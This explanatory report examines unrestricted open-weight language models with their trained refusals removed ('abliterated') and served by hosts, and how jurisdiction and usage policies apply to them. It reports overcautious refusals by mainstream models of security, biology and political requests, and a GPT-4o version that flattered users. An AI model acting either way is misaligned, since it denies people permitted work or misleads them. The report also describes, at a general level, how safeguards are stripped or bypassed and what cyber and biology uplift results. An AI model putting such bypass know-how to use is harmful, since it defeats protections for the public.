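# Unrestricted language models served from permissive jurisdictions

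## What does it mean to serve an unrestricted model from a permissive jurisdiction?

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to text. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy of them and enough suitable chips can run it. Engineers call running a trained model inference, and a business that does this for other people is a host. Often the host is the developer or a partner under contract, so the developer's limits on the model apply to every customer. An unrestricted model is one that a host offers with most or all of those limits removed. Serving it from a permissive jurisdiction means selling access over the internet to people elsewhere, from a country whose law does not forbid the service or whose authorities do not enforce the ban. Offshore banks and data havens have operated in much the same way.

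Only someone who has a model's weights can serve it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and outsiders can only send requests to a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are freely available for download. People often call these models open source, but most releases leave out the training data and code, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their framework is joint work by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, which itself releases open weights. The framework also notes that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release.

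A developer can withdraw a closed model, but downloaded copies of an open-weight model keep working even if the developer withdraws it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. It could not do the same for every copy of gpt-oss-120b, because it had published that model's weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports more than three million downloads of gpt-oss-120b a month from the model repository Hugging Face.

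### Which safeguards travel with the weights

Safeguards are everything that limits what a model will do for a user, and a new host gets only those contained in the weights. The main one is trained refusal, in which the developer trains the model to decline certain requests. Some developers also remove hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, and that knowledge is then missing wherever the weights are hosted.

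Filters are programs separate from the model. One reads the prompt before the model does, and another checks the answer before the user sees it. A developer can publish its filters with the weights, but whoever runs the model can leave them off. The remaining safeguards exist only on the developer's servers and concern the customer more than the model: identity checks, monitoring for patterns of abuse, caps on the number of requests, and bans.

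Tse and colleagues rank the filtering of training data among the most durable defences, so they slightly overstate their case when they conclude that after release "safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply". Casper and colleagues read the current evidence for the durability of filtering as favourable where developers remove whole fields of science or engineering, and much less so where they try to use filtering to instil a general disposition, such as refusing harmful requests.

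"Unrestricted" is a matter of degree. A host that runs an open-weight model unmodified already offers less protection than the developer's own service, because the weights include the trained refusals but not the service's other safeguards. Another host may remove the refusals, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judges much easier than defeating a closed model's safeguards, and then add a few limits of its own.

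### One request, from user to chip

People pay a host for a model that is free to download mostly because of the hardware it requires. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run. A host supplies both to customers who have only a browser.

When such a customer types a question, it travels over an encrypted connection to the host, whose software decrypts it, passes it to the model and sends back the answer. The host can ordinarily read both the question and the answer, so it has a better view of the request than any other party. It can keep or discard a log, refuse the request or close the account, but the business of an unrestricted service is to answer such requests.

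The host probably rents its machines from a compute provider, a company that runs data centres full of AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) describes how such a company could help a regulator by protecting the weights on its machines from theft, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and cutting them off. A provider has billing details and knows how many chips a customer uses and for how long. The paper argues that the provider could probably use this data to distinguish the training of a large model from inference at scale.

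The compute provider could not tell from such data whether the model refuses anything. That would require inspecting the customer's code or traffic, and *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) treats customers who rent hardware for their own inference as a hard case that might require advances in confidential computing, which uses hardware that keeps data hidden from the machine's operator even during processing. Such hardware might allow an automatic check that exposes nothing else. But *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes its usual purpose as hiding a model's weights from the cloud operator and users' inputs from the model's provider, so it could equally leave the compute provider able to see less. The matter is partly hypothetical for now, since *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes a substantial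 gap between demonstrations and production systems.

The compute provider does have the blunt power to cut off a customer entirely. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) observes that a customer rejected by one provider can split its work among several others, or among several countries.

The chip that does the model's arithmetic is the last link in the chain. Its manufacturer normally doesn't see the request. The manufacturer and the governments that license exports can exercise control earlier, when somebody buys or ships the hardware.

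The developer of an open-weight model appears nowhere in this chain. It cannot see the request, and it has no switch.

### Where an unrestricted model comes from

The obvious source of an unrestricted model is an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Once a skilled team has removed them and published the result, people without that skill can download the model or rent access to it. One company already sells browser access to altered versions of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*.

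A developer can also supply a less guarded version itself, usually to customers it has vetted, such as security researchers. If that version stays on the developer's servers, the developer can still monitor it and withdraw it. If the weights go to the customer's premises, the developer depends largely on the contract. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) recorded that the German company Aleph Alpha did not publish its weights but did provide them to customers on their own premises.

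Model weights can also be stolen. Heim and colleagues count them among the assets that attract attackers, because they take a great deal of money and research to produce and because the finished model is useful for crime or espionage. Once a thief has a copy, the developer is in roughly the same position as one that published its weights. Its filters and account monitoring run on its own servers, so they don't cover the copy. The developer cannot recall the file and may not know who has it.

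Resold access looks the same to a customer as access from a host, but it works differently. The reseller opens accounts with the developer of a closed model, or with an authorised partner, and forwards other people's requests, perhaps rewording them to get past refusals. It isn't a host, because it doesn't have the weights or run the model. Each request still goes through the developer's or partner's service, where it is subject to any filters in use and counts against an account. Even if the reseller moves to a permissive country, the developer can slow or ban that account, or have the partner do so, and the reseller's product stops working until it finds another.

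Resale can still do harm while it lasts. Tse and colleagues mention that customers have overridden guardrails with the tools developers offer for customising hosted models, and Klyman thinks developers of closed models probably can't enforce their policies in many cases. But a developer can end resale, whereas it can't stop someone who holds a copy of a model from hosting it.

### Five places that "jurisdiction" can mean

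An online model service has several locations at once, so saying it is "in" a country is less clear than saying so of a restaurant. For example, an invented company called Larkfield sells an unrestricted model by subscription. The countries below are arbitrary, and the example does not depend on their actual AI laws.

| What "jurisdiction" can mean | Larkfield's case | Why that state might claim authority |
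|---|---|---|
| The host's country of incorporation | Uruguay | Larkfield is a Uruguayan company |
| Where its staff live | Portugal | The engineers work on Portuguese soil |
| Where the servers stand | Malaysia | The inference takes place on Malaysian soil |
| Where the users are | Germany | The answers have their effects in Germany |
| Whose law governs the chips | United States | Export rules can attach conditions to the chips |

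Jurisdiction over such a service rests mainly on two principles of international law. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct that happens on its territory or has substantial effects there, which covers servers, staff and users. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) set out both principles in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* and stress that a legal claim does not guarantee control. Several governments can have a valid claim on the same data centre, and which one prevails depends on its power to enforce, existing agreements and whether the company cooperates.

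The nationality principle also complicates the row about servers. If an American company runs the Malaysian data centre, the United States has jurisdiction over Larkfield's supplier for reasons unrelated to the chips. This arrangement is common. Among 775 data centre projects outside the United States, Richardson and colleagues found American operators in 18 percent, but those projects made up 48 percent of the total investment. The figures are rough because they use announced investment as a stand-in for computing power, they stop in the third quarter of 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for more than half the projects. Still, they are enough to show that hosting a service abroad does not by itself put it out of American reach.

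So a jurisdiction can be permissive for Larkfield in one row of the table and not in another. When people say a service has "gone offshore", they usually mean that the company's registration or its servers have moved, while its users have generally stayed where they were.

### Why usage policies bind weakly once weights are public

Most large developers try to govern how others use their models through an acceptable use policy, a list of forbidden purposes in a contract or licence. Klyman collected the policies of 30 developers in 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Twelve of the 30 published the weights of their main model. Developers that publish weights have few ways even to learn of a breach when the model runs on a user's own computer or with an unrelated host, whereas closed developers can enforce their policies by limiting or banning users.

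Many open-weight models come with no list of prohibited uses. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 21.2 percent referred to a use policy, while 61.4 percent carried a permissive open-source licence. These licences grant such broad rights to use, change and pass on the model that a separate list of prohibitions fits poorly with them, and Chae and colleagues think the licence will often prevail. Alibaba, whose Qwen models made up nearly a fifth of the sample, has published a usage policy, but neither the models' documentation nor their licences mention it.

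Licence restrictions also get lost when people build software on models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers dropped restrictive clauses in 35.5 percent of model-to-software transitions by applying a more permissive licence.

Even with better paperwork, a model licence might not be enforceable against a host. Such a licence is essentially a copyright licence, and Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights probably can't be copyrighted. If so, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds at most the people who dealt with the developer. A host that copied the weights from a stranger's upload may never have agreed to any terms. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued over such terms for damages or an injunction, and the only enforcement they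 found was the suspension of some accounts.

The policies still have some use. Klyman expects most companies to comply because their lawyers dislike the risk, and most users have no wish to do what the policies forbid. But a business that sells an unrestricted model has already decided to disregard them, and Henderson and Lemley would rather rely on statutes than on private terms against such a business. They cite a suit that the San Francisco City Attorney filed in August 2024, under California's Business and Professions Code, against the owners of websites that misused open image models to make intimate pictures of people without their consent. The developers of those models had brought no such case. A public suit needs a defendant whom the court can reach, and Larkfield would be much harder to reach because its company, staff and servers are in three other jurisdictions.

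## Do such services exist, and where are they hosted?

At least one such service exists, and it operates openly from California. Abliteration, a Palo Alto startup founded in 2025, sells access to open-weight models after removing most of their trained refusals. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no" on its website. On 31 August 2026 it launched a modified version of GLM-5.3, a model Z.AI had released earlier that month.

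### What Abliteration sells

The company shares its name with abliteration, a technique that locates the parts of a model's weights responsible for refusals and alters them. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, quotes the company's claim that the base model's reasoning and coding ability "carry over unchanged", but reports no independent measurement of either.

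The base model is certainly capable. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that it is strong at building complete cyber exploits without human help. They also cite the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The government assessment is probably the better evidence, because Fasano and colleagues published through Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI.

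According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), Abliteration doesn't offer its modified weights for download. It runs the model itself and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's own software send requests, so it is a host rather than a reseller. Its customers are spared the trouble of coaxing the model, but they are probably paying mostly for the hardware, as with any host. In simulated tests of the original model, GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues got past the safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques.

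The service keeps a few limits. A spokesperson told Wright that the models won't write text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm, and in September they could not produce images or video. The company is also working on preventing violence, according to SC Media, and it offers a moderation layer that lets customers set their own limits. So customers make most of the decisions a developer normally would.

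*Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its 'Unrestricted AI'* (Wright, 2026) reports that the model complied when TechCrunch reporters asked for code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and for help cultivating a dangerous pathogen. Its answers may still have been wrong or useless.

Abliteration says its service helps people who protect computer systems. One of its founders, whom SC Media identifies only as Devon, wants defenders to "move as fast as possible" by modelling what bad actors would do. Security teams need to imitate attackers when they test their own networks, and a model that won't write an exploit is little help with that. Some cybersecurity firms find such tools valuable for advanced testing, while others would rather adapt existing models themselves.

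The weak point in this defence is that the company has no robust way to establish who its customers are, so attackers as well as defenders can open accounts. Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to use them for harm. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, criticises the US government. Wright quotes him as alarmed that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities "without any regulation".

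It is unclear who buys the service. Wright thinks it is aimed at developers frustrated by mainstream safeguards, especially Anthropic's. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Neither Wright nor SC Media names a customer or gives a price or number of users, so there is no good basis for estimating the size of the business.

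The company has kept operating since the September coverage, and on 23 October 2026 it launched what it called a cheaper alternative. The new model is built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer. (Wright's article also names GLM-5.3 as the basis at one point, but the company's announcement specifies DeepSeek.) It accepts pictures as well as text and can take in a million tokens, or fragments of words, at once. That same week, researchers disclosed two major vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language used by roughly seven in ten websites, and Wright points out that attackers might want the model as much as defenders do.

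Abliteration advertises zero retention of prompts and answers. If it keeps that promise, nobody could later reconstruct from its records what a customer had asked. The change of base model shows that the company depends little on any one developer, and it would still have a product if Z.AI stopped publishing weights. If the number 1017 on the DeepSeek release is a date, as it appears to be, the modified version was on sale within six days of that release.

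### How many modified models there are

Hosts can choose from thousands of free models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration is only one way to remove safeguards, but NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, found that abliterated models outnumber those made with other methods. If NCITE compared them with all other methods combined, the total number of models with safeguards removed was between 6,000 and 12,000.

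NPR does not explain how anyone identified the 6,000 models. A search by name or label would miss unlabeled models and count the same model several times if people had repackaged it in different sizes and formats. These errors are less likely to account for the tenfold growth, although some of it may reflect the growth of Hugging Face.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a popular tool for removing safeguards, told the Financial Times that people had used it to create more than 3,500 models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. The article, which The Irish Times also ran as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), attributes these figures to him and gives no count of its own. He has an interest in showing that his tool is popular. His 3,500 models probably overlap with NPR's 6,000, so the two figures can't simply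 be added.

Thirteen million downloads for all of Weidmann's models is also less than it sounds. At the rate Casper and colleagues reported, gpt-oss-120b alone, with its refusals intact, would reach that total in a little over four months. Downloads can also exceed users, since one person or automated system may fetch the same file many times.

The reporting shows that such models have become easy to make. The Financial Times used Weidmann's tool to remove the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, without specialist hardware. Weidmann said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. Google called abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that a laptop costing about $400 is enough to do it. His company evaluates the safety of AI models, so he benefits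 from concern about the problem, but his claim is consistent with the Financial Times's trial.

These figures count model files rather than hosted services. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, likewise tracked models that people can deploy on their own machines. Hosts would have to be counted separately, and there are probably far fewer of them, since someone who is content with a small model has no need to rent one.

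A hosted service can also be stricter than models that people can download. In tests by the Financial Times and Alice, an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, one of the two subjects that Abliteration says it blocks. A host can impose such a block on all its customers, but not on people who run a model on their own computers.

### Where the sellers are

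Anyone can find abliterated models, and the tools for making them, with an ordinary search engine. People share them on the public sites of Hugging Face and GitHub, both large American companies. After NCITE demonstrated such models to members of Congress in April 2026, Representative Andy Ogles of Tennessee said the software was available on "kind of the black market", a description that doesn't fit these sites well. GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content which directly supports unlawful attacks but permits source code that could help someone develop malware, because the code has educational value and benefits the security community.

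Abliteration is just as visible. It announces its products on X, and its spokesperson answers reporters' questions. But of the five places that "jurisdiction" can mean, only the company's base, Palo Alto, is publicly known. Wright doesn't say where it is incorporated, where its servers are or where its users live. As for the chips, McGuire says that American technology is "actively enabling" the development and operation of such models, but he gives no details. The servers could be abroad, but a business run from Palo Alto would still be within reach of American law.

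This shows that a company can sell an unrestricted model openly from the United States, but not that most sellers are there. Abliteration is easy to find because it seeks publicity, and a host that concealed its location would be much less likely to appear in Gizmodo or on NPR. The number of other hosts and the countries they operate from are unknown, though Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted in September that Abliteration's launch would set off a "grey market" of companies offering similar products.

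The sources here also include no documented example of a host that picked a country for its lax rules on AI. This is only weak evidence that no such hosts exist. NPR and the Financial Times were investigating models that people download, and Wright was writing about one company in California, so they would not necessarily have come across an offshore host.

A seller would gain little by leaving the United States. No federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, according to Wright, and the government's voluntary pre-release checks exempt open-source models. A company that moved abroad would still need chips, a way to take payments and customers who trusted it. Abliteration says it sells to product owners and defenders, and such businesses probably prefer a supplier they can meet and, if necessary, sue. An offshore address would make those sales harder.

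That reasoning depends on American rules staying roughly as they are, and some critics want them to change. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, for example, calls for obligations that extend along the supply chain to companies that provide inference, which would include a host like Abliteration. A seller under such obligations would have to weigh the cost of complying against the cost of moving.

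Weidmann told NPR that he is working to keep his tool available to the public if platforms such as Hugging Face take down abliterated models. He is concerned about restrictions imposed by private companies. He also only has to move software, whereas a host that left the country would have to find somewhere else to run a very large model.

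## What do users gain, and what harm can follow?

People who pay for an unrestricted model want answers that ordinary models refuse to give. How much they gain depends partly on how often those refusals are unreasonable. The most careful test of this covers political speech.

### Political criticism

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board tested ten commercial models from six developers, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The Board is an independent body that reviews how Meta treats free expression. In March 2026 its researchers asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick criticising leaders and institutions in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively punish criticism of the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States have no laws against it or rarely if ever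 enforce them. The models refused 34 percent of requests about the places that punish criticism and 14 percent of requests about the rest.

The researchers sent every prompt in English from an Australian internet address, mostly to servers in the United States. They turned off the cloud companies' extra content filters and repeated each prompt five times. They collected 13,524 responses, including those to five further prompts that asked for opinions or for material about violence. An evasive answer, such as a limerick with no criticism in it, counted as a refusal.

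Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the Thai king and referred to lèse-majesté laws, which forbid insulting a monarch, even though nobody in the experiment was in Thailand. In *An Export We Don't Want*, Suzor, a member of the Board, argues that such effects could amount to "censorship-by-proxy". He thinks inadequate checks by developers could explain many of them without any deliberate censorship.

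The Oversight Board says it can't determine why the models refused, and the reasons models give for refusing are unreliable. A simple legal explanation is harder to accept because Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, where people are free to criticise the government, compared with 47.5 percent for the other four countries in Taiwan's group. The main result also rests on only two prompts. When the researchers asked for opinions instead, the models refused 41 percent of the time whether or not the country punished criticism.

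The Board didn't test any unrestricted models, so its results support the case for them only indirectly. Among the ten models it did test, Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 percent of requests about the restrictive countries and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so someone who wants a flyer can often get it by switching to another mainstream model. When the models did give opinions, they were more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger. Abliteration targets refusals, so it would not necessarily correct this political slant.

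An unrestricted foreign host could matter more to someone living under such a government, a case the Board did not test. But the host can read what its customers write. The UK AI Security Institute lists private hosting, with no data returning to the developer, among the benefits of open-weight models. A dissident who only needs help writing a flyer could get that privacy by running a small model on a home computer, without having to trust a foreign host.

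### Security and biology research

Professional users have complained most loudly about Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Anthropic checks every request with classifiers, which are small automated systems, and normally passes flagged requests to a less capable model. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, collects complaints from security specialists. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM's X-Force said that Fable refused even to read a blog post if it was related to security. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, said that asking for secure code was enough to be switched to the weaker model. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

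Anthropic concedes much of this. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In the company's own testing, an August update cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 percent, but Anthropic still calls Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development. On its help page, Anthropic also tells security users to expect Fable 5 to pass many of their requests to the weaker model.

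Useful and harmful work can look the same. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A classifier that blocks questions about toxins will block similar drug research as well as attempts to poison someone.

Refusals also hinder people who check AI companies' claims. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test prompts or sent them to the weaker model. Some testers withheld their own prompts because Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days. Separate safeguards, which Anthropic at first hid from users, limited the model's help with building advanced language models. After open-source researchers and safety experts protested, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that "we made the wrong tradeoff" and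 said it would make the safeguards visible.

These complaints show that the safeguards hinder some users, but not how many. An unrestricted open-weight model is also not a full substitute for Fable 5. In July 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of the model that Abliteration altered in August. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places its cyber skills below those of Claude Opus 4.8, which handled Fable's flagged requests at launch. A researcher who switched to an altered GLM would therefore get more answers, but perhaps worse ones. Anthropic also runs a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards, which helps people who can prove their credentials but probably does little for amateurs or for researchers without an institution.

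Some jobs require harmful output. A tester who has to imitate an attacker, for example, can't do so with a model that refuses such requests. Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice told WXXI News, in its NPR story, that models without guardrails can help catch bad actors and support cybersecurity research. Samuel Hunter, who directs academic research at the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, said police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks. Both were describing possible uses, and the story includes no example of an investigation that depended on such a model.

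### Should only the powerful have unrestricted models?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes the popular tool for removing safeguards, defends unrestricted models on political as well as practical grounds. He told NPR that a very small set of companies decides what AI may say, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, this "will lock in power structure forever". He sees a model as a tool like a search engine, and criminal use as a consequence of that.

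Part of his premise is correct. Anthropic first released Mythos, which is related to Fable but more powerful and less restricted, only to selected companies and organisations. According to Сизов, it later extended access to hundreds of organisations in 15 countries, but individuals could not simply sign up. UK AISI also credits open-weight systems with reducing market concentration and allowing many more people to test them for flaws.

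Removing the refusals from an open-weight model does not make it as capable as Mythos. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 percent and an early version of Mythos at 57.2 percent. Users of a hosted service also depend on its owner, who can change the model, raise the price or close their accounts.

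Weidmann's argument is most persuasive for political speech, fiction and other requests where a bad answer does limited damage. It is much weaker where one person could injure thousands, because wider access doesn't give the victims comparable protection. Cybersecurity falls between the two, because defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws.

### Cyberattack

Reports of misuse are mostly anecdotes. Alice found a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted to bypass a model's guardrails to make scam calls, and another user recommended Weidmann's tool. This shows that would-be criminals know about altered models. NPR doesn't say whether anyone made the calls.

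Government tests provide better evidence of what the models can do. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but did not refuse any of ten longer tasks in which it worked as an agent, using software tools over many steps to build an exploit. A customer hardly needs a version with refusals removed for that kind of work. CAISI did not test such altered versions, so it did not directly measure what abliteration changes.

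Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, did better two weeks later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which the model attacked a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

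The institutes also tested it on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The best models did so in 20 tasks on average.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders responding to the attack, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a built-in route to the goal. But the security firm Irregular found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was substantially more reliable over long operations than earlier open-weight models, recovering from failed approaches and keeping track of the attack's progress. This reliability would matter to an unskilled attacker, who might be unable to correct the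 model when it went wrong.

These results may already understate what a customer can rent, because Z.AI released the more cyber-capable GLM-5.3 in August.

The claim that unrestricted services will cause many more successful attacks remains conjecture. Security researchers told NPR that companies using the best closed models to find and repair flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open-weight models. That advantage depends on companies installing the repairs promptly, and small organisations probably benefit least.

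### Biological and chemical weapons

None of the reporting on altered models documents anyone using one to make a biological or chemical weapon. The relevant question is therefore how much uplift these models provide. The Combating Terrorism Center defines uplift as the difference between what a person could assemble from ordinary public sources and what the model provides. Under this definition, a confident but wrong answer provides no uplift.

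*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on whether language models help novices with laboratory biology. In a real laboratory, 153 people with minimal experience of such work spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off. Participants received training in safety and in using language models, but not in the laboratory work.

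The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) did so, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

Among participants with AI, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the chance of success or more than doubled it.

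The trial therefore makes a huge effect from those models unlikely, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers had expected around 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. They calculated that they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They had also simplified the DNA work, and participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, both of which someone building a weapon would need to do.

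The age of the models is a more serious limit on what the trial shows today. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. By July 2026 CAISI had judged GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. So a customer can probably now rent an unrestricted model more capable than anything most participants used. But CAISI based its judgement on software, science and mathematics rather than laboratory coaching, so it doesn't prove that newer models help more with laboratory work.

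Better models would plausibly help with only some of the work. In the trial, models frequently proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and newer systems make fewer such mistakes. Users may also have since learned to ask better questions. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

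UK AISI has reported a much larger effect on planning, an earlier stage of the work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* summarises the institute's first report on AI trends, published in December 2025. Non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus as those using the internet alone. This is compatible with the trial, since writing a workable plan is easier than carrying it out.

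Anthropic claims that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else. The company has tested the model more closely than outsiders have, but it makes this claim while defending its own restrictions. Fable 5 is also a closed model, so an unrestricted host does not have it.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than American models. The test measured compliance and detail but not accuracy. Filtering the training data could limit such answers even after a model's refusals are removed. But UK AISI found in October 2026 that although filtering was effective in open-weight protein models, its effects did not necessarily last through further training.

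There is less evidence about chemical weapons. Transformer reports rapid improvement on potentially dangerous chemical tasks, but the trial and the fivefold figure both concern viruses. The Strategist's *Uncensored AI models pose an urgent risk to global security* (2025) argues that someone with an uncensored model can easily simulate the output of a team of experts. It is an opinion piece that offers no experimental evidence, and the novices in Hong's trial did not perform like a team of experts even with the best models of their day.

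### Sexual abuse material

According to NPR, people have used popular chatbots with their guardrails in place to generate deepfake child sexual abuse images. The documented use of altered models is less specific. Several people on X said they had used them to make pornography, which is distinct from child sexual abuse material.

The Financial Times's test of an altered Gemma 3 showed that such models can write abuse stories. Hosting such a text model would add little to the harm, because anyone with an adequate home computer could already produce the same material. Hosting image models could do more damage, because customers would no longer need a powerful graphics card.

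Hosts can reduce this harm with little effect on their other customers, as Abliteration says it does. Police and researchers have much less use for new abuse stories than for simulated cyberattacks, and a host can block the whole subject without deciding who deserves access. It is unknown whether hosts that seek less publicity do the same.

### Encouragement of violent or vulnerable users

The most direct report of terrorist interest comes from the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, which found someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research the explosives needed to destroy Trump Tower. The claim might have been a boast, and NPR's coverage doesn't say whether the AI's answer was correct.

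Hunter worries more about the tone of altered models than about the information they provide. In demonstrations, he has seen them respond to a plan with lines such as "Oh, what a great idea to create this bomb". He fears that a person with no other social contact might take this as real encouragement. Nobody has shown how often that happens, or whether an altered model is more likely than an ordinary one to push someone into violence.

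Ordinary models carry some of these risks too. People have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence, and some parents say chatbots encouraged their children to harm themselves. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 flattered users even with all its safeguards in place. Flattery and refusal are separate behaviors, so removing refusals would not create the cheerful manner that troubles Hunter, but it would let a model keep that manner while answering requests it would otherwise refuse.

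Two of the prompts in the Oversight Board's test asked for an argument justifying violence against a leader or institution, or for a satirical poem that depicted or endorsed it. The ten models refused these prompts more than 90 percent of the time. Some such requests might come from students or satirists, who would gain from an unrestricted model, but the model would also comply with a lonely person planning an attack.

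A developer that monitors accounts can notice a pattern of alarming messages and respond, but a host that keeps no records would have trouble doing so because it would see each conversation only as it happens.

### What does a hosted service add?

Marginal risk is the harm people can do with a service beyond what they could do without it. It depends on their next best option, which might be a search engine, a model on a home computer or a closed model.

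Hong's trial compared AI directly with ordinary internet use and found that AI gave novices in a laboratory a modest benefit at most. The comparison is less reassuring for cyberattacks, because Kimi K3 can carry out much of an attack, whereas a search engine can find a description of a software flaw. The person renting the model may not need to understand every step.

People can already generate plenty of unrestricted text on a home computer. The Strategist points out that even users with no technical background can run an uncensored model within minutes, with no company monitoring them. But the models that fit on such machines are far smaller than the ones in the government tests. Forkast puts the download of Kimi K3 at about 1.56 terabytes, roughly 50 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes of memory could hold. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented data-centre chips. Compression can shrink a model,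 though it usually reduces its quality, but hardly enough to fit the largest ones on a cheap laptop.

Hosting therefore mainly adds access to models that are too large for home hardware. Someone with enough money and skill could rent the same chips and run the downloaded weights themselves, so a hosted service helps people who lack one or the other most. These people may be unable to use the model's answers in biology, as most novices in the trial were, but in cyberattacks the model can make up for more of what they don't know.

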